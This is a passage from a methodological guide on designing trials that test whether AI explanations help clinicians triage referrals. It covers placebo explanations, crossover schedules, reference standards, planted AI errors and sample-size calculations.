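A more recent randomised trial also cannot isolate the effect of the explanation, because no group received the AI's diagnoses without its reasoning. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. It listed diagnoses with evidence for and against each, compared them with the physician's own, then answered questions. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the physician or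 the AI went first. The researchers attribute the gain to the customised design, because an earlier trial with the same cases and the ordinary model found no significant gain. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so experience may also explain the difference. Including a group that used the ordinary model in the new trial would have provided much better evidence.

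A group without AI is still useful because it shows whether the whole tool does more good than harm. The drawback is that people in this group know they have no AI. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people performed better and responded faster when they believed an AI was assisting them, even though the AI was fake and the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. This effect inflates the AI's apparent benefit in any comparison with a no-AI group, but it largely cancels out when both groups have the same AI and only one has the explanation.

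A study with only two groups should compare the recommendation alone with the recommendation plus the explanation. If there is room for a third group, it should be the placebo group or, if the main worry is that the explanation merely persuades clinicians, a group that sees a plain statement of the tool's accuracy.

### Making a placebo explanation

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from social psychology experiments in which people complied more readily with a request that gave a reason, even an empty one. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested this with a prototype app that recommends meals. Thirty people saw no explanation, an empty one or a real one, and trust was similar for empty and real explanations. Each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a difference, and it measured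 trust with a questionnaire rather than by what people chose.

Empty or misleading reasons can also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but not faithful, than when it gave none. If a placebo explanation lowers the following rate, a real explanation that has no effect will look persuasive by comparison. A trial with a placebo group therefore still needs a group that sees the recommendation alone.

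A written placebo for Mrs Tranter might be: "The system compared this referral with the criteria for all five categories, and Routine was the closest match." This sentence would fit any Routine recommendation and contains nothing about her or the model's reasons. It should be about as long as the real rationale, so that both take about the same time to read.

Highlighting is harder to imitate. Random shading might fall on "Thank you for seeing", which looks like a fault and could make clinicians distrust the tool, or on "swollen for seven weeks", which would alert them to the error. Limiting the shading to clinical phrases makes it look normal, but it will then fall on important ones more often. Researchers need to inspect every placebo before the trial and ask a few clinicians who are not taking part whether it looks genuine. Copying the explanation from another patient's referral doesn't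 work, because it gives the clinician false information about the case.

A placebo also involves deceiving clinicians, so the researchers have to tell them about it afterwards. It should be used in a simulation, where no patient's appointment depends on it.

### Keeping the recommendations identical

Every group with AI must see the same recommendation for the same referral. Otherwise, a difference between groups could come from better or worse advice. A language model may choose different categories if one prompt asks for only a category and another also asks for a rationale. Its output may also vary from one run to the next, as Everett and colleagues saw when physicians entered the same case and received different diagnoses.

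What clinicians type can change the advice too. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently, even when the physician had already pasted in an answer. In a check of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it had seen the physician's answer. The researchers interpret this as the model anchoring on what it had seen, though some of the physicians who went second may have deliberately chosen different diagnoses from the AI's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that such input can make the advice better or worse. In that study, the prompt told the model to ask clinicians whether they wanted to share their own assessment first, so the advice could depend on whether each clinician chose to do so.

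Researchers can keep the recommendation the same across groups by running the model once on each referral before the trial and storing the output. Every group then sees the same category, wording and confidence score. Researchers should generate the rationale afterwards, or hide it from the groups that aren't meant to see it. Clinicians can't have a free conversation with the model if its output is stored. If the conversation is part of the explanation, researchers can fix the recommendation and the opening rationale, then let clinicians ask questions and record whether the model changes its advice.

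The same principle works outside the laboratory. In an NHS chest X-ray trial listed in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies, staff have the AI's findings for every patient, and only the timing varies between days.

### One condition per clinician, or all of them

Researchers can assign each clinician to a single condition or have every clinician work under all of them. The second approach needs far fewer people because each clinician serves as their own comparison. Suppose 40 clinicians each triage 40 referrals, and their average accuracy is 70%, with a standard deviation of ten points between clinicians. If half the clinicians see explanations and half don't, the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points. If everyone triages 20 referrals with explanations and 20 without, it falls to about 2.3 points. Separate groups would need about 116 clinicians to reach the same precision.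 The advantage shrinks if explanations help some clinicians more than others.

When each clinician works under both conditions, the first can affect behaviour in the second, which is called **carry-over**. A rheumatologist who sees "osteoarthritis" at the top of the factor list ten times will learn that the tool gives that word a lot of weight, and will remember this after the explanations disappear. The explanations then still help in the condition without them, which shrinks the measured effect. Clinicians who see plain recommendations first learn much less about the model, so carry-over differs between the two orders, and averaging them does not remove the problem. Clinicians who see both conditions can also guess what the study is about.

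*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) used both approaches. In the first experiment, each person tried only one system, so that trying one would not affect their view of the other. In the second, each person tried both, to increase statistical power.

Clinicians also get faster as they learn the screen, and they get tired. If everyone sees the recommendations alone first and the explanations second, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of practice and fatigue. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) illustrates the problem. In the first round, radiologists looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans and gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. After a break long enough to forget the cases, they received figures on their own accuracy and the AI's, then worked with the AI's prediction visible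 from the start. Any change between rounds could have come from seeing the prediction earlier, the feedback or the experience of the first round.

Clinicians also can't triage the same letter twice without remembering it, so each condition needs its own referrals. Randomising clinicians among four schedules takes care of both problems:

| Schedule | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A with explanations | Set B without |
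| 2 | Set A without explanations | Set B with |
| 3 | Set B with explanations | Set A without |
| 4 | Set B without explanations | Set A with |

Each set of referrals appears equally often with and without explanations, and each condition comes first equally often. The researchers can also analyse the first blocks alone, as a trial with separate groups. That estimate is less precise but free of carry-over. If it is much larger than the estimate from both blocks, carry-over is a likely reason. Separate groups are better for comparing explanation with no explanation when enough clinicians are available.

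Researchers should randomise individual clinicians where they can. Everett and colleagues randomised whole online sessions of up to five people. Their groups ended up with 43 and 27 physicians, and one hospital supplied 35% of the larger group and 56% of the smaller one.

### Human-first or AI-first

In a **human-first** trial, clinicians commit to a decision, then see the recommendation and can revise their decision. In an **AI-first** trial, they see the recommendation from the start.

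Human-first trials record the clinician's own decision on every case before showing the AI's recommendation, so researchers can set aside cases where the two already agreed. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people answered a question, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. Among those with no experience of AI who read written explanations, 77% switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right, but 73% also switched from a right answer when the AI was wrong. Experienced users who read the same kind of explanation switched less often (51% and 37%) and were better at telling good suggestions from bad. An AI-first trial can't produce these figures because it doesn't record what participants would have answered alone.

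The baseline also replaces a separate no-AI group, but imperfectly, because clinicians have considered the case twice by the time they give a final answer, and some would have corrected themselves without any AI. The human-first ECG readers answered three times, first alone, then after the AI's diagnosis, and then after the explanation. Some of the novices' four-point gain at the last step may have come from the extra chance to think, and a placebo explanation at that step would have shown how much.

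More seriously, committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that veterinary radiologists who had recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether or not the AI was right. AI-first trials carry the opposite risk, anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes anchoring as giving too much weight to the first information received.

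Cabitza and colleagues crossed the two orders with the presence or absence of explanations. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

| Readers | Unaided | Human-first, AI only | Human-first, with explanation | AI-first, AI only | AI-first, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, less experienced | 77% | 84% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| Knee MRI, more experienced | 81% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
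| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

In the knee study, explanations lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points when the radiologist went first and raised it by one or two when the AI went first. A trial that used only one order would therefore have reached a different conclusion depending on which order it used. The study had 12 radiologists, and none of the differences between individual conditions was statistically significant, so the results are a reason to take order seriously but don't show which order suits explanations.

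AI-first readers were more accurate overall in both studies, by a very large margin in the ECG study. The AI there was right only 70% of the time, so readers who scored 82% or 83% must have corrected many of its errors. The novices in the human-first group read only 45% of the tracings correctly on their own, so that many corrections would be surprising from a group with the same skill. But the AI-first group never gave unaided answers, so nobody can check whether the two groups started out equally skilled. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found a much smaller AI-first advantage of three points, which could easily be due to chance. The advantage was about nine points on the final diagnosis and next steps alone.

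A triage trial should normally use the order that the service plans to use, and keep it the same in every explanation group. That will often be AI-first, since a tool meant to save time can't do so if clinicians must first decide without it. Researchers can measure each clinician's baseline skill by having everyone triage a few referrals before the AI is introduced. They can measure how hard each of the trial's referrals is by having a separate group read them without AI. If the service hasn't chosen an order, a trial can randomise the order too, but estimating how it changes the explanation's effect takes about four times as many clinicians as estimating the average effect with the same precision.

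### Vignettes, simulated meetings and shadow use

Most experiments on AI advice use **vignettes**, written or on-screen cases that stand in for live patients. Researchers can choose the AI's errors, give everyone the same cases and recruit clinicians from many hospitals. The drawbacks for diagnosis, according to Everett and colleagues, are that real doctors have to gather the information a vignette supplies, and that language models may do unusually well on vignettes because their training text contains so many.

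The first of these objections is weaker for referral triage, because the job is to read letters about patients one hasn't met. An online trial can use real letters with the names removed. It still leaves out the older notes in the patient's record, the shortage of appointments, the interruptions and the knowledge that a patient will bear the consequences. Volunteers may also like AI more than their colleagues do. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, before trying the tool, 91% of participants were open to using AI for complex reasoning.

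**Simulated team meetings** suit services that decide in groups, such as community mental health teams. Researchers can observe whether an explanation gives a junior member grounds to challenge a consultant, or ends the discussion early. These studies need many participants because each team makes a joint decision and counts as one observation. Forty clinicians in teams of five provide only eight independent observations. Martin, Kristeleit and colleagues (2023) tested a decision-support system for breast cancer meetings using two triage teams of two people each, with and without the system. With so few teams, one unusually cautious member could shift the result.

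**Shadow use** means running the tool on real incoming referrals while keeping its output from the clinician who makes the decision. A second clinician, with no power over the patient's care, triages the same referral with the tool. The letters, the mix of patients and the tool's errors are all real. If researchers randomise whether the second clinician sees the explanation, they can isolate the explanation's effect without exposing patients to risk from the AI's advice. But serious errors may be rare, and the right answer may not be known until a specialist sees the patient. The second clinician also knows that their decision won't affect the patient's care. The study needs a rule for alerting the service if that clinician spots a patient in danger.

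A sensible sequence is to test the explanation first with vignettes, to find out whether it has any effect, then in shadow use, to see whether the effect persists with ordinary referrals, and finally in live care. Team meetings belong in the sequence only where teams make the decisions.

### CHRONOSIG, a plan to test a whole tool

*CHRONOSIG* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2021) describes an Oxford project with an unusually detailed plan for testing a triage tool with clinicians. The tool was meant to help community mental health teams decide which team should take a patient. It would read the referral and any earlier notes in the patient's health record, in date order, and turn them into a numerical "signature". A classifier trained on past decisions would then score each team.

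In the protocol's example, teams W, X, Y and Z score [0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1]. The tool recommends Team Y. It also reports a confidence level based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the score for each team. H ranges from 0, when one team has all the probability and confidence is highest, to 2, when four teams share it equally and confidence is lowest. In the example H is 1.69, close to the maximum, yet according to the mock-up's caption the tool recommends Team Y "with high confidence". Entropy can also mislead. Scores of [0, 0.5, 0.5, 0] give an H of 1, so the tool would appear more confident than in the example, even though two teams tie for the top score.

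The mock-up offers two explanations. One is a view of the referral that highlights the features behind the recommendation. The other is a map of all the patients in the training data, with similar patients close together and the new patient marked. The map appears beside a number for how closely the new patient resembles those previously referred to Team Y and an estimate of how likely the team is to accept the referral.

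Joyce and colleagues planned to test the tool in simulated triage meetings of mental health professionals. A team with the tool and a team without it would triage the same past patients, whose records the developers had kept out of training. Testing it on live referrals would have been premature and a risk to patients, according to the protocol. If the results were good, a controlled trial in real services would follow.

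The primary outcome was the difference between the teams in the time spent on each patient. There were three secondary outcomes:

- agreement within each team
- agreement between the two teams, as a check on whether the tool was biasing decisions
- cases where the tool's recommendations were consistently at odds with the teams' decisions

A patient researcher would also observe the meetings and record which information the teams used, whether they justified their decisions, and what caused disagreements.

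This plan tests the whole tool, so if the team with CHRONOSIG finished sooner, the cause could be the recommendation, the confidence level, the highlighting or the map. The explanations might slow a team down while the recommendation speeds it up by more. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the trial needs another group of teams that sees the recommendation and its confidence level, but not the highlighted text or the map. The difference between that group and the teams with the full tool is the effect of the explanations. A group with random highlighting could show whether it matters which words the tool highlights, and separate groups for the highlighting and the map would show which of them was responsible for the effect.

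The outcomes also don't measure whether the teams' decisions were right. If the two teams disagree, the tool may have misled one of them or corrected its mistakes. The historical decisions can't show which happened, since the protocol describes existing triage as capricious, so an independent panel would have to judge each referral first. The design also needs several teams in each group, or teams that work both with and without the tool in random order, because with only one team in each group, a talkative chair could account for the whole difference in time.

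Three years later, the project published a working model. *Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care* (Taylor, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2024) reports that it identified the right team for 98% of referrals. The task was narrower than real triage, because the model chose among only five specialist services, such as those for eating disorders and for older adults, and only for patients whom one of them had accepted. A team counted as having accepted a patient if the referral was still open after 14 days, and the researchers had no expert decisions to compare this with. They also defined each case as the referral plus any notes from the care that followed, up to discharge, so the model may have read notes by the accepting team that would not exist yet when a clinician triages a patient. Taylor and colleagues list a mixed-methods study of how clinicians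 behave with the tool as future work.

Searches of the web, PubMed and arXiv found no published results from the simulated meetings. An undated page from Oxford Academic Health Partners, *Augmenting clinical decision making with Chronosig*, describes simulations with triage teams as under way. The project has also changed direction. *Evaluating AI-augmented decision support tool to assist referrals into secondary mental healthcare*, from the regional innovation network Oxford AHSN, reports on interviews with people who might use or buy the tool. They valued its summary of a patient's history but wanted more evidence that it could send patients to the right team. Joyce says there that the feedback led the project to "rapidly revise and pivot". By the time of the patient focus group in September 2024, the proposed use was identifying people with difficult-to-treat depression. A trial of that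 version would need a new reference standard, because clinicians would be deciding whether a patient has the condition rather than which team should take the referral.

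## Choosing the cases, the AI errors and the number of clinicians

To calculate how often clinicians follow right and wrong recommendations, researchers need to know which recommendations were right. They can judge this from the service's past decision, an expert panel, or the patient's later diagnosis or treatment, though none of these is fully reliable.

### Past decisions

Past triage decisions are the easiest standard to obtain, because every service has thousands of them. Maarseveen, Glas and colleagues (2025), in *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage through data driven screening*, give a reason to distrust them. They collected 8,044 GP letters about patients seen at 12 Dutch rheumatology clinics and trained models to predict each patient's diagnosis from the letter. Of 1,225 letters not used in training, 100 concerned patients who turned out to have rheumatoid arthritis,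 which can destroy joints if treatment starts late. These patients did not get appointments significantly sooner than the others (P = 0.061). Of the 61 patients with the shortest waits, about eight had rheumatoid arthritis. When the researchers ranked the letters by the model's score, about 28 of the top 61 were for patients with the disease.

A trial that treated the clinics' order as correct would therefore mark clinicians wrong for moving many arthritis patients forward. But waiting time only roughly reflects the triage decision, since it also depends on free slots and when the patient can come. The median wait here was seven days, so there was little room to see anyone sooner.

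Recorded urgency categories avoid that problem, but they can still be wrong. Roberts cites an older rheumatology series in which the urgency grade changed after the consultation in almost half of cases, and about one in six truly urgent patients had a referral grade that was too low. Using past decisions as the standard also makes a tool trained on them look more accurate than it is. If the clinic habitually under-triaged patients like Mrs Tranter, the tool will do the same, and its recommendation will match the standard and be scored as correct.

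### Expert panels

A panel reads the same letter as the clinicians in the trial, with more time and without seeing the AI's recommendation, so its answer is a fair standard for what a careful reader could have concluded.

Panels are better at identifying gross errors than at choosing between neighbouring categories. Pairs of Roberts's four rheumatologists chose the same category 68% of the time and were within one category of each other 98% of the time. For nine of the 20 referrals, at least one rheumatologist named two categories. *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)* (2026) found far worse agreement between two ophthalmologists, only 0.22 beyond chance, possibly because the urgency bands were narrow. Merging bands raises agreement but hides any error within a merged band.

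In Shorthouse and colleagues' study of London physiotherapists, agreement was only slightly higher in the most senior pay band (0.39) than in the most junior (0.35). A single expert, even a senior one, is a weak standard because nobody can tell that expert's habits from the right answer. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) used cases that a language model had helped to draft from a 2010 textbook, and only one physician reviewed them.

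Even a large panel follows local norms. Roberts's panel chose the longest safe wait, but a service with shorter queues might use a different rule. A panel also can't know what the GP left out of the letter.

### Later diagnosis and later treatment

The patient's later diagnosis supplies some of that missing information, but it can make a reasonable triage decision look like a mistake. A rheumatologist on Maarseveen's team reviewed a sample of the letters and found that the GP had not suspected rheumatoid arthritis in 62% of the patients who had it. Some of those letters may have given a triaging clinician no reason to treat the referral as urgent.

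A standard based on diagnosis can also classify correct triage as over-triage. Two of Roberts's referrals described an acutely swollen joint that the GP thought was crystal arthritis, the group of conditions that includes gout. The panel graded both as Emergency because an infected joint had to be ruled out. Seeing such a patient that day would be right even if the diagnosis turned out to be gout.

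A single diagnosis is also a poor measure of urgency. Maarseveen and colleagues ranked patients by whether they had rheumatoid arthritis, so a patient with giant cell arteritis, which threatens sight, would count as a false alarm if the model put them first. Recorded diagnoses are not always correct either. About 5% of diagnosed patients later received a second diagnosis code, which could mean a second condition or an initial mistake. To reduce these errors, the researchers counted patients as having rheumatoid arthritis only if they had the code, started a disease-modifying drug and stayed in follow-up for at least three months.

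That definition makes treatment part of the standard, and treatment depends on what the clinic offered and the patient accepted. Someone with rheumatoid arthritis who refused the drug or moved away after two months would count as not having the disease. The team also trained a model to predict which patients would stay under a rheumatologist for more than three months. Median follow-up in the training data was 92 days, almost exactly the cutoff, so moving one appointment could change a patient's label.

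Care received can also reflect access more than need. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an American algorithm that used past health spending to measure illness. Less money had gone to Black patients than to equally ill White patients, so the algorithm overlooked many Black patients who needed extra care. In a simulation that used a direct measure of illness instead, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 18% to 47%.

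Diagnosis and treatment data also don't exist for patients the clinic turned away, so a trial that relies on these data can't test decisions to reject a referral.

For most trials, the best standard is a panel of at least three clinicians, preferably from more than one service, who read each letter independently and then agree on a range of acceptable categories. The patient's later diagnosis can serve as a check. If it is surprising, another clinician who doesn't know the diagnosis can read the letter.

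Mistakes in the standard distort w, the rate at which clinicians follow wrong recommendations, the most because there are usually few wrong recommendations. Suppose a tool with two options is right on 80 of 100 referrals, and the standard misjudges 10% of referrals at random. The standard will label 26 recommendations as wrong, but eight of them will be right. If clinicians actually follow 75% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, the measured gap between the two rates will be about 17 points instead of 25. Researchers should therefore count a recommendation as wrong only if it falls outside the panel's whole acceptable range.

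### Real errors and planted errors

If every AI recommendation in a trial is correct, the results cannot show whether an explanation is useful or merely persuasive. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only correct advice and acknowledges this as a limitation.

Wrong recommendations can be the tool's own mistakes, or researchers can plant them by changing a right answer to a wrong one. Planting gives researchers full control over the number and type of errors. But if the tool rated a patient Urgent and the researchers change this to Routine, the tool's explanation will still support Urgent. The researchers then have to write a new explanation, so the trial measures how clinicians respond to that instead of to the tool's explanation.

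The explanation that accompanies a real AI error may contain clues that the AI is wrong. Maarseveen and colleagues found that when their model gave high scores to patients without rheumatoid arthritis, the letters often contained "RA" or the GP's code for rheumatic complaints. Highlighting that text would show a clinician that the score rested on the GP's suspicion. Researchers can look for real errors in the rheumatology comparison, because Roberts has published all 2,760 model outputs with the rationales and the four rheumatologists' separate ratings. However, the best models got only two of the 20 referrals wrong, so most of the available errors come from weaker models and may be cruder than those of a tool that a service would buy.

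A compromise is to edit the letter rather than the AI's output. Researchers can add a misleading sentence, such as the GP's request for help with "her osteoarthritis", and run the tool again. If it now makes a mistake, both the error and its explanation are genuine, and the original and edited letters form a matched pair.

Real AI errors also have a drawback, because clinicians often find the same cases hard and may make the same mistakes unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients. An AI suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave a matching wrong diagnosis 57% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who couldn't.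 The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to +37), so even 98 consultations with wrong advice were too few to establish whether the AI had misled anyone.

Studies that plant AI errors also need to measure how often clinicians make the same errors without AI. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023) planted false AI alarms on eight normal chest X-rays. Radiologists called 51% of these X-rays abnormal without AI and 80% to 86% with it, depending on how the AI's result was presented.

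*Reply to* Rosenbacke and colleagues, part of an exchange about AI errors in medicine, distinguishes "false confirmation" from "false conflict". In a false confirmation, the AI is wrong and agrees with a clinician who is also wrong. In a false conflict, it contradicts a clinician who is right. An explanation can mislead a clinician only in a false conflict, because in a false confirmation the clinician is already wrong and the explanation can at best expose the mistake. The separate group will read the letters without AI to measure how hard they are, and their answers will also show which situation each AI error is likely to create.

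### Missed urgent patients, false alarms and subtle errors

The cases should include both urgent patients the AI misses and false alarms, because clinicians may respond to these errors differently. In Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi's *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (2022), 157 GPs judged written cases before and after seeing a cancer risk score. They were more likely to change their referral decision when the score was higher than their own estimate than when it was lower. If triage clinicians behave the same way, a trial with mostly false alarms will show more over-reliance than a trial with mostly missed urgent patients.

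Misses are still dangerous, because a clinician may stop looking when the tool has found nothing. Sánchez describes an experiment with ten breast-screening readers in which median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A random sample of a tool's errors may contain few misses. Roberts recommends setting triage tools to err towards over-triage, and most of such a tool's errors would be false alarms. Researchers should therefore choose a fixed number of misses and a fixed number of false alarms, and report separately how often clinicians follow the AI on each.

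Errors should also vary in how easy they are to spot. If the tool rates a patient with sudden loss of vision as Routine, almost everyone will object with or without an explanation, so the case can't show the explanation's effect. If most unaided clinicians make the same mistake as the tool, the panel should recheck its own answer. The most informative errors are those that only some unaided clinicians would make. Mrs Tranter's referral could be an example.

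Obvious errors might destroy trust in everything else the tool recommends. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 American adults and an AI that drew diagrams. People who had seen it fail on easy diagrams later offered an average of $0.23 to use it, compared with $0.25 from people who had seen it fail on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians may be less forgiving of a tool that misses something a medical student would catch.

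### How often the tool should be wrong

A tool that is right 95% of the time makes one or two errors in 30 referrals. That is too few to analyse, so researchers usually add more. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment with wrong suggestions on 12 of 40 test cases, and a trial of diagnostic reasoning with errors in three of six vignettes. The review notes that the mammography error rate was far higher than in clinical systems, and does not treat the result as an estimate of harm in routine screening.

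Adding AI errors to a trial does not bias the results if clinicians would follow the same share of right and wrong recommendations from a tool that made fewer mistakes. The trial measures the share of right recommendations they follow (r) separately from the share of wrong ones (w), so researchers can combine the two using the tool's real accuracy. If frequent errors make clinicians distrust the tool, the trial will underestimate both rates.

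Anthis and colleagues found that people offered less to use an AI when they had seen it make more errors, with averages of $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 after one, three and five errors in ten attempts. But participants saw every error and then a summary of the error rate. In most triage experiments, clinicians aren't told which recommendations were wrong, and this seems to matter a great deal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to distrust the chatbot that was always wrong.

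A separate group of students had scored 47% on these difficult questions when choosing between two options. Clinicians can recognise many errors without being told, and some lose trust as a result. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that in 16 Kenyan clinics, a minority of poor responses reduced clinicians' confidence in the tool, and they ignored many of its useful recommendations.

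Distrust of the AI is a bigger problem when the explanations cause it than when it builds up equally in both groups. If explanations make errors easier to notice, clinicians who see explanations will become sceptical sooner, and a trial with too many errors will exaggerate this difference. One wrong recommendation in five is a reasonable compromise. Researchers can put the referrals in a different random order for each clinician, give no feedback until the end, and check whether clinicians follow the AI less often as the session goes on.

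Researchers have to give every group the same information about the AI's accuracy, in the same words. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people sorted images with help from an AI that was wrong on one type of image. In the first phase, those told that the AI was "20% wrong" made errors on 13% of images of that type, compared with 20% for those told it was "80% correct" and 29% for those told nothing.

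### How many clinicians the trial needs

Suppose 20 clinicians see the AI's recommendations with explanations and another 20 see only the recommendations. Each clinician judges 30 referrals, and the AI's recommendation is wrong for six of them, so each group makes 120 decisions about wrong recommendations. These decisions are not independent, because a clinician who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept another. The within-clinician correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if a clinician's decisions are no more alike than those of different clinicians, and 1 if each clinician accepts either all the wrong recommendations or none.

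The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the number of decisions a trial needs. For *m* wrong recommendations per clinician:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.1, or 1.5. The 120 decisions therefore carry as much information as 80 independent ones. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of independent decisions needed in each group:

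n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [w₁(1 − w₁) + w₂(1 − w₂)] / (w₁ − w₂)²

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two groups' following rates for wrong recommendations, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. If clinicians without explanations follow half of the wrong recommendations, w₁(1 − w₁) is 0.25. If we also use 0.25 for the second group, 80 decisions per group are enough to detect a difference of about 22 points. The trial would probably detect a drop in over-reliance from 50% to 28%. A drop to 40% would still matter to patients, but the trial would fail to detect it about three times in four.

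| Clinicians per group | Wrong recommendations each | ρ | Effective decisions per group | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 0.1 | 80 | 22 points |
| 20 | 6 | 0.2 | 60 | 26 points |
| 20 | 3 | 0.1 | 50 | 28 points |
| 20 | 12 | 0.1 | 114 | 19 points |
| 40 | 6 | 0.1 | 160 | 16 points |
| 80 | 6 | 0.1 | 320 | 11 points |

Halving the detectable difference from 22 points to 11 takes four times as many clinicians, 160 in total. Having each clinician judge more wrong recommendations helps much less than adding clinicians. At a ρ of 0.1, 20 clinicians provide at most 200 effective decisions, however many referrals they judge. If all 40 clinicians work both with and without explanations, judging three wrong recommendations in each condition, the trial could detect a difference of about 17 points. This assumes that carry-over is negligible and that explanations affect all clinicians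 about equally.

Published studies have used different values for ρ. Kostopoulou and colleagues estimated 0.088 from pilot data. With 20 cases per GP, this gave a design effect of 2.68 and a minimum of 116 GPs. *Patient factors associated with conveyance decision-making by Emergency Medical Services professionals*, a vignette study of ambulance staff, assumed 0.2. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (2024) needed 124 comparisons if the correlation was low, and obtained 140 from 20 radiologists who read seven scans each. If ρ had been 0.1, those 140 would have provided only as much information as about 88 independent comparisons. Naqvi and colleagues call ignoring such clustering a particularly common error. In the triage example, treating all 600 decisions in each group as independent would suggest that the trial could detect a difference of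 8 points in the overall following rate.

A 22-point effect is also optimistic. According to Naqvi and colleagues, studies in health professions education that compare two active interventions often find differences of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. If clinicians follow about half of the AI's recommendations, that is about 5 to 15 percentage points. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that telling GPs how researchers had developed and validated the algorithm had no discernible effect on their decisions. A trial with 40 clinicians can rule out a very large effect of explanations, but a non-significant result would not show that explanations make no difference, so the trial report should include the confidence interval.

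### Six errors are a small sample

If a trial includes six AI errors, adding clinicians gives a more precise estimate of the explanation's effect on those six, but doesn't show what would happen with other errors. An explanation might make one error easier to notice and another harder. Suppose its effect on how often clinicians follow the AI varies between errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average over six errors then has a standard error of 20/√6, or about 8 points, even with an unlimited number of clinicians. Researchers could be reasonably sure of detecting an effect that holds for the tool's errors in general only if the true average effect were at least about 23 points. The problem is worst when each condition has only one case in which the AI is wrong, as in one glaucoma trial, because researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the peculiarities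 of that case.

The remedy is to use more errors without giving each clinician more work. Researchers could collect 30 wrong recommendations and divide them into five sets of six, each with the same mix of missed urgent patients and false alarms. Four clinicians in each group would judge each set. The 40 clinicians would still make 240 decisions about wrong advice, but the standard error due to the choice of errors would fall from about 8 points to less than 4. To find 30 real errors from a tool that is right 90% of the time, the panel would have to read about 300 letters, which may take longer than the trial itself.

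The analysis has to allow for differences between referrals as well as between clinicians. Kostopoulou and colleagues and Cusacovich and colleagues both used models that let the average response vary by clinician and by case. A trial of explanations should also let the effect of the explanation vary from case to case. Otherwise its confidence interval will apply only to the errors that the researchers chose.

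## Measuring what clinicians do with the advice

For each decision, a triage trial records the category the clinician chose, the time taken, and sometimes the category they had chosen before the recommendation appeared. Researchers can calculate several measures of reliance from these data, and the measures can give conflicting results for the same decisions.

### Agreement, switching and following rates

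Suppose clinicians triage 100 referrals as urgent or routine, deciding once before they see a tool's recommendation and again afterwards, and never change a decision that the tool agreed with. The tool is right on 80 referrals. On those 80, their first decision matched the tool's on 60 and differed on 20, and they switch on 10 of those 20. On the 20 referrals where the tool is wrong, their first decision was the same error on eight and differed on 12, and they switch on six of those 12.

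| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final decisions that match the tool ÷ all decisions | 84/100 = 84% |
| Switching | Decisions changed to match the tool ÷ first decisions that differed | 16/32 = 50% |
| Following, right recommendations (r) | Right recommendations followed ÷ all right recommendations | 70/80 = 88% |
| Following, wrong recommendations (w) | Wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | 14/20 = 70% |
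| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right recommendation ÷ cases where only the tool was right | 10/20 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first decisions kept ÷ cases where only the clinician was right | 6/12 = 50% |

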